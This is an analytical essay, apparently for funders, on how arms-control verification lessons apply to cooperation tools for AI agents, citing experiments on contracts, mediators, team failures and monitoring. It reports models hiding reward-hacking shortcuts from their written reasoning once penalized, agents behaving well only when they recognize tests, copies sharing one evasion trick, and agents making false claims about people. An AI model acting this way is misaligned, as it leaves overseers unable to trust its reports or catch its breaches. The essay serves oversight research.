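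The six tests also come from a handful of cases, judged with hindsight. It would be a mistake to add up scores, since one failure can make a tool useless. Here is how five candidates seem to do:

| Test | Verified logs | Contracts needing everyone's consent | Trusted mediator | Reputation system | Model of a rival's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named obstacle | Yes, secret breaches | Yes, promises that bind nobody | Yes, if both sides will delegate | Partly, if future partners look at the record | No |
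| Reveals little else | Yes, if the output is only pass or fail | Mostly, though the terms may reveal plans | Depends on what it has to know | No, it exposes past dealings | No, it works by exposing secrets |
| Shared and trusted | If both sides can inspect the hardware | Yes, both can read the terms | Only if neither side controls it | Only if fake ratings are rare | No, one side keeps it private |
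| Tried against evasion | Barely | In simple games | In simple games | In simple games, with poor results | Its purpose is often evasion |
| Ready early | In part | Yes for simple deals | In part | Yes | Yes, companies will build it anyway |
| Useful without a deal | Yes, for audits | Little | Some | Yes | Yes, but often at others' expense |

Verified logs do best in the table, partly because of where the tests came from. Modeling a rival's weaknesses does worst, and neglectedness strengthens the case against funding it, because any company whose business depends on negotiating already has a reason to pay for it.

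The row on evasion shows the biggest gap, and ARIA plans to fill some of it with a public competition. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes an arena where AI agents will run organizations in a small real economy, make payments and sell products, with several million pounds in prizes. Amodo is helping to build the arena, which ARIA expects to open in early 2027. In an earlier project, described in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro and two colleagues studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow contracts by themselves.

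### Two negotiating agents

Suppose two delivery companies have spare warehouse space at different times of year. Their AI agents negotiate a deal under which each company offers its spare space to the other before selling it to anyone else. Both companies would gain, but either agent could secretly sell the best space to a third company and report that none was free.

As in the first inspection example, a company gains 1 from an undetected breach and loses 4 from a detected one, here because its partner ends the arrangement. A breach therefore benefits the company on average only if the chance of detection is below 0.2.

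| Tool | Chance of detection | Average gain from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 |
| Verified logs | 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0 |
| A better model of the other company | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 |

Secure hardware could log every booking and report only whether the company had first offered the space to its partner, which would keep customers and prices private. With these logs, a company would lose money on a breach that would otherwise be profitable. Both companies need such a log, and each has to believe that the other's works.

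A better model of the other company does not improve the chance of detecting a breach and could even lower it. If one agent learned which weeks its partner never checks, the chance of detection might fall to 0.05, and the average gain from a breach would rise to 0.75.

Which tool helps depends on what is blocking the deal. If neither company knew that the other had spare space, logs would not help, but a better understanding of the partner's needs would lead to a deal. The threshold also depends on how much a company gains from an undetected breach. If that gain were 3, the threshold would rise to 3/7, or about 0.43, and logs that catch 40 percent of breaches would fall just short.

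The same logs could help a cartel. If the two companies secretly agreed to keep storage prices high, each would be tempted to undercut the other, and the logs would help them enforce the agreement at their customers' expense. None of the six tests would detect this. Arms control is not much of a guide here, because most outsiders gained when the superpowers tested fewer weapons in the atmosphere. A funder would have to consider separately who is left out of the deal, and might insist that regulators can read the logs.

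### What helps groups of AI agents cooperate

Researchers can now compare some of the candidates directly in experiments. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games, where players may cooperate or defect, and told each model to maximize its own points. They then added different arrangements to the games and scored the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

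| Arrangement | Average payoff | Average payoff after successful models crowd out the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements can in principle support full cooperation among rational players, so differences in the results reflect how well the models used them. The results are encouraging for two of the 2020 candidates, mediators and multilateral commitments. Reputation worked poorly. When the models could see a new partner's record, they cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with those that had no history.

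In these games, the players voted on a contract, and the software then tracked every move and made the payments automatically, so no one could secretly breach it. Contracts outside a laboratory would lack this advantage. In the warehouse example, a contract could work the same way only with the logs. The result therefore supports advancing verified records as well as contracts.

Unilateral threats did poorly in a different experiment. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in charge of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Only 77 of 285 conditional threats, or 27 percent, led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and damaged its credibility by consistently failing to follow through. This fits the suggestion that multilateral commitments favor cooperation more than unilateral ones do. But it doesn't show that unilateral commitment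 devices are harmless, since a tool that forced GPT-5.2 to carry out its threats might have made them more effective and the crises more dangerous.

Groups also fail when nobody has a reason to cheat. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95 percent would bring the average cost to about $1,445. Each agent or team therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

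Teams of Mythos Preview agents, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from tests of a team on a different task.

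Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviors statistically account for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, who had authority to change any part of the code, with a written safety specification from the manager. The test about named obstacles helps explain these results. The agents already shared a goal and had nothing to hide from each other, so they mostly didn't need more communication, but they lacked someone whose job was to check the whole system.

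Agents that serve different people have more to disagree about. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 scenarios across four settings in which several users needed the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared one coordinator acting for everybody with a team in which every user had a separate agent, and the teams did worse in all four settings. When Claude Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget, teams that could exchange messages completed work worth 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator and 7 percent for teams that could not exchange messages.

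Messages helped a great deal there but not everywhere. In the clinic, teams using Opus 5 did better without direct messages, booking urgent patients successfully in 81 percent of cases against about 70 percent with them. They still had shared patient notes. The remedies that worked also differed:

- **Computing budget:** A team lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When told to rank jobs by value, it beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users.
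- **Clinic:** Firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent.
- **Group orders and bookings:** Agents often committed to a purchase before reading a message that would have changed it. A check that blocked the purchase until they had read their messages rescued 73 percent of failed Opus 5 runs, against 46 percent for simply running them again. Appointing a lead barely helped.

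The last of these does well on the tests. It removes one specific obstacle, reveals nothing new about any user and gives no agent power over another. The coordinator, by contrast, usually performed well because it saw every user's request, which rivals would seldom accept. Paliskara and colleagues also found that, with either Claude model, agents made false claims about people in more than half of the team runs on this task. Cheap talk may therefore be less safe than the 2020 argument suggests, because an agent can ignore a misleading message only if it recognizes the message as misleading.

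Sharing true information can backfire. In the traffic experiment *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a warning sent to everyone led AI agents to keep avoiding a road that would have saved time. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than an hour, and no agent did. The paper attributes this to the agents being too alike, because copies of one model tend to respond to the same message in the same way. It recommends testing whole populations of agents, since choices that look sensible individually can add up to a bad result.

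General progress in AI may not solve these problems by itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) tested eight models by having ten copies of each work on shared tasks for 20 rounds. The models' results barely correlated with their scores on a popular ranking of general ability (R² = 0.025). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the other experiments also suggest that general progress may not be enough. The gap between teams and single agents showed no clear trend with capability. In the games without any added arrangement, the newer models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games.

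## How do cooperative capabilities in AI agents differ from verification technology?

The most important difference is that AI agents can use cooperative skills for other purposes. An agent that has learned to negotiate, keep promises or predict its partners brings those abilities to everything it does, including making threats, whereas a seismometer only records how the ground moves. The arms control precedent applies fairly well to records, secure hardware and other equipment outside the agents, but poorly to the agents' own skills.

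The differences are worth examining in detail because, as Hatz points out, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why.

### Instruments outside the agent and skills inside it

Receiving a standardized seismograph in the 1960s did not improve a country's bombs or its ability to threaten others with them. Verification equipment still carried risks, since a satellite that can count missile silos can also help to target them. These risks came from the data, and governments could reduce them by limiting what the equipment collected, as they did at the Votkinsk missile factory.

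An agent's skills are harder to confine to cooperation than verification technology is. Suppose a company improves its purchasing agent's ability to work out what a supplier needs, so that the agent can propose deals that suit both sides. The agent can use the same ability to estimate how long the supplier would survive without an order, and then demand a lower price. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the problem starts in training, because it can be hard to teach cooperative skill without also teaching coercion and competition.

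Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe simulations that put five language models in charge of states. Each model could negotiate trade agreements and send messages, but also launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. The models mostly chose peaceful actions, but all of them escalated early on, sometimes abruptly, and most occasionally chose violence or a nuclear strike. A model that gets better at predicting its opponents could use that skill for any of these actions.

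Several of the candidate cooperative capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues listed in 2020 are equipment or procedures that an agent can use without absorbing them as skills. If every cooperative capability were an absorbed skill, the verification precedent would be of little use.

| What a funder might pay for | Where it sits | How the other side can examine it | What it does if the agent makes threats |
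|---|---|---|---|
| Verified log of an agent's actions | Outside | By inspecting the hardware | Records them |
| Contract software that pays automatically | Outside | By reading the terms | Little, since both sides have to consent |
| Shared record of past dealings | Outside | By reading it | May show them to future partners |
| Hardware that enforces one party's promise | Outside | By inspecting the hardware | Can make them credible |
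| Skill at predicting a partner | Inside | Only by testing the agent | Helps to choose them |
| Skill at persuasion | Inside | Only by testing the agent | Helps to deliver them |
| Tendency to keep one's word | Inside | Only by testing the agent | May lead the agent to carry them out |

A tool can be outside the agent and still be unsafe, as with the hardware that enforces one party's promise. A mediator could belong in either half of the table. A short program that both sides can read resembles the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, but a mediator that is another language model has skills of its own, and both sides have to trust it much as they would trust a person.

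Rivals can also share simple equipment more easily than complex equipment. Hatz's review describes a study by Ding of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because each risked exposing sensitive information. Engineers from two companies could inspect a logging device together, part by part, but they could not do this with a trained model, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

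### When checking changes the evidence

An underground explosion produces seismic waves whether or not anyone is monitoring it. A state could change the conditions of a test, for instance by detonating the device in a cavity, but not the physics that links an explosion to its waves. Analysts' knowledge from one test therefore helped them interpret the next.

An agent's conduct and its account of that conduct both come from training, and checks on either can influence that training. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on Google's blog, describes a training run in which a penalty for earning a good grade without doing the task properly was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite this run as a reason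 Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results:

- Features of the model's solutions that usually go with shortcuts became 26 percent more common.
- Words about such shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the written reasoning.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

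If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, and the model took 100 at the start, its reasoning would have mentioned about 89 of them. By the end, it would have taken 126 and mentioned about 80. The true number would have risen by about a quarter, but a reviewer who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have reported a fall of about 10 percent, and one who searched for incriminating words would have reported a fall of 61 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

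Reviewers may also not know how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures this ability did not yet exist.

Arms control still offers some guidance. An agent's written reasoning is more like a state's declaration of its weapons than a seismic record. Inspectors who relied mostly on declarations missed Iraq's secret nuclear facilities, and later agreements worked better because governments checked declarations against other evidence. For an agent, the closest equivalent to a seismic record is a log of the files it opened, the messages it sent and the payments it made. Google noticed the hidden shortcuts because it examined the model's solutions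 as well as its reasoning.

AI testers can also rerun an event, which arms inspectors could not do. After the Vela satellite recorded a flash on 22 September 1979, nobody could replay that day to find out whether it would record the flash again. But a tester can copy an agent, restore its starting point and run the same negotiation hundreds of times, with a visible monitor in half of the runs. If the agent secretly breaks its promise in 2 percent of negotiations, 100 runs have an 87 percent chance of showing at least one breach, and 200 runs have a 98 percent chance.

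This works only if the agent behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere. Suppose it recognizes nine tests in ten and keeps its promises in those. Breaches then occur in only 0.2 percent of runs, and 100 runs have an 18 percent chance of showing one. Testers would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 percent chance. That may be feasible, but they would first have to know how often the agent recognizes a test, which is hard to find out from the outside.

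The Google result therefore seriously weakens the case for any scheme that relies on an agent's own account of itself, but it matters much less for schemes that rely on records of what the agent did, provided the agent cannot alter them.

### Good faith has no yield

The TTBT could set its limit at 150 kilotons because an explosion's yield is a physical quantity. American and Soviet experts argued for years about how to estimate yields, but measurements at the test sites largely settled the matter. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that trained experts can independently validate such measurements against objective standards. They see no comparable measurement for AI that could reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all specialists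 would accept.

Suppose two companies' agents promise each other to negotiate in good faith, and one opens with an extreme offer. It may have followed its owner's instructions, misjudged the market, or tried to waste the other's time. The message could be the same in all three cases, so an inspector might not be able to tell from it whether the agent broke its promise.

The lack of a measure may also affect which skills improve. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked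 models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Judging whether a partner has acted fairly is probably more like grading an argument than testing code. If so, fair dealing by AI agents will tend to lag behind their technical skill unless somebody makes a special effort to improve it. That strengthens the case for funding work on cooperation, but also makes it hard for funders to tell whether their money has worked.

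Negotiators can often get around the problem by choosing a promise that is easier to verify. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a car that wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car would make room if it could be sure that the first would cross its lane and not stay in it. A camera can check this by recording the first car's position at a certain time, so the second car doesn't need to know whether the first is acting in good faith.

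Arms negotiators did much the same. They cared about the danger of war, but they wrote treaties about silos and kilotons. The superpowers then put several warheads on each missile without breaking the freeze on launchers. Agents could find similar gaps. In the example of the two delivery companies, an agent could offer its partner the spare warehouse space first, as promised, but at a price nobody would pay. The companies would have to add a rule about prices, and perhaps another after that. So agents can verify some promises about as well as states could, but they may have to give up on broad ones.

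### Many agents with private owners

Three governments negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and everyone knew who would answer for a breach, but many companies now run thousands of copies of one AI agent. If 100 agents each had to make a separate checking arrangement with every other, they would need 4,950 arrangements, while the two superpowers needed one. The number of connections grows more slowly in a shared system, since 100 agents that write to a common log need only 100. The International Monitoring System works this way, with one network serving every member state.

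Running many copies of an AI agent can make cheating easier or harder to detect. Suppose 100 copies all break the same deal, and monitors have an independent 1 percent chance of catching each. The monitors then have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, and from that one they can learn what to look for in the other 99. But copies tend to behave alike, so the chances may not be independent. If the same trick hides all of them, the monitors' chance of catching any stays close to 1 percent.

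Private ownership also changes who controls an inspection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the assessment's findings depended on them.

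This is the transparency-security trade-off applied to trade secrets instead of military secrets. The company also had a power that Moscow lacked, since the American inspectors at Votkinsk reported to their own government regardless of what their hosts thought of the findings. Fujimoto and Benz also cite former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, who say that private companies have different incentives from governments and may undervalue the national interest.

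Agreements are easier to enforce against companies in one respect, because courts can punish them, whereas no court could punish the Soviet Union. Daley would use this even in an agreement between states, by having national law require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. Courts raise L, the loss from getting caught, without relying on the other party to retaliate. If a breach gains a company 1 and lawsuits raise its loss from 4 to 9, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

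The penalty for cheating has to fall on an agent's owner, because a company can delete an agent that cheated and start a fresh copy with a clean record at almost no cost. If owners are penalized, the number of agents and their private ownership weaken the arms control precedent less than they seem to, and agreements between companies may sometimes be easier to keep than treaties were.

### Decades for seismology, months for AI

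Seismologists had about ten years to improve the methods of 1958 to the point where they could have monitored the magnitude 4.75 limit, and diplomats could still use their work decades later. AI changes much faster. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. METR (2026) found that the time horizons of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

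METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the same tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger human testers worked on the harder tasks, which remains untested. A program can check the results of most of the tasks, so the trend may be weak evidence about skill at cooperation.

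Sandia built its unattended seismic station in less than 18 months, which was quick for verification equipment. At the current rate, AI agents' time horizons would double five times in 18 months, to 32 times their current length. Engineers who started building a tamper-proof log today and took that long would have to defend it against far more capable agents. The time left to respond to cheating may also be short. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

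Late detection is also less useful for AI than for missiles. A forbidden missile found in an INF inspection was a single object that its owner could still destroy. If monitors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning".

Some forecasters expect the pace to rise further. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts partly because of this. They all now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will likely bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI. They published quickly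 and warned that their modeling might contain errors, but if they are roughly right, there is about a year to do work that took seismologists ten years.

AI could probably speed up some verification research too. A program can check whether an attack on a log succeeds, so AI should be good at finding and repairing weaknesses in logging software, though attackers would get the same help. Judging by METR's experiment with evaluations, AI seems less useful so far for designing good tests of how agents behave. The fast pace of AI progress therefore probably hurts efforts to measure cooperative skills more than efforts to build verification instruments.

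The risk of leaks is also an argument for starting AI safety research early. Hatz's review describes how the philosopher Toby Ord draws this lesson from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite very strict security. Ord rejects plans to leave safety research until just before the most powerful systems arrive, because he expects key ideas to leak, which would keep rivals close behind and leave hardly any time for safety work.

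### Paying for cooperation without paying for capability

In 1959 the US government could hire seismologists without making its bombs more powerful. Some of the planned nuclear tests could also have served weapons research, but most of the money went to instruments and the study of the Earth.

Funders may not be able to separate cooperative skill from general capability in the same way, because a language model acquires both largely through the same training. Teaching a model to keep track of what several partners know and want could also make it better at planning, persuasion and deception, so a funder could speed up the dangers along with the benefits.

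There is little evidence on whether a funder can work on cooperation separately from general ability. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* found a weak link between the two, which hints that this is possible. But the study did not examine whether work on cooperation makes models more capable in general.

A reliable measure of cooperation could have side effects. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the results, so developers could use the measure to train agents. The agents might learn to cooperate better, or they might only learn to score well. Google's experience with written reasoning is a reason to keep some of the tests out of training.

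The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes between what a system can do and what it tends to do. In the games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, contracts greatly improved cooperation without any change to the models, which could already cooperate but had lacked a reason to. Funding contracts, logs or mediators adds little to what the models can do, much as seismic networks added little to any country's nuclear weapons.

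Another defense of funding skills is that a grant adds little danger because companies will develop them anyway. If so, the grant also does little for cooperation. To be worth the money, it would need to change what the skill is used for or who gets it first.

### Which differences matter most

The differences matter in roughly this order, starting with the one that weakens the precedent most:

1. Skills go wherever the agent goes. A funder cannot confine a skill to good uses, and none of the Cold War tools had this problem to anything like the same degree.
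2. Agents can change under checking. Reruns and logs are a good answer only as long as agents cannot recognize most tests or alter the logs.
3. AI capabilities change within months. Starting early and testing in short cycles can help, but no choice of tool avoids the problem altogether.
4. Cooperative skill may come with general capability. This could deserve a higher place, but nobody has shown how strong the link is.
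5. Good faith has no measure. Arms negotiators managed with limits on things they could count, and agents can do the same for narrower promises.
6. Agents are numerous and private companies run them. This complicates negotiations, but courts and shared logs make up for much of it.

For a funder who pays only for instruments outside the agent, the pace of change becomes the most important difference, because such instruments largely avoid the problems of portable skills and general capability. A log that no agent can tamper with in 2026 may be easy to defeat in 2028.
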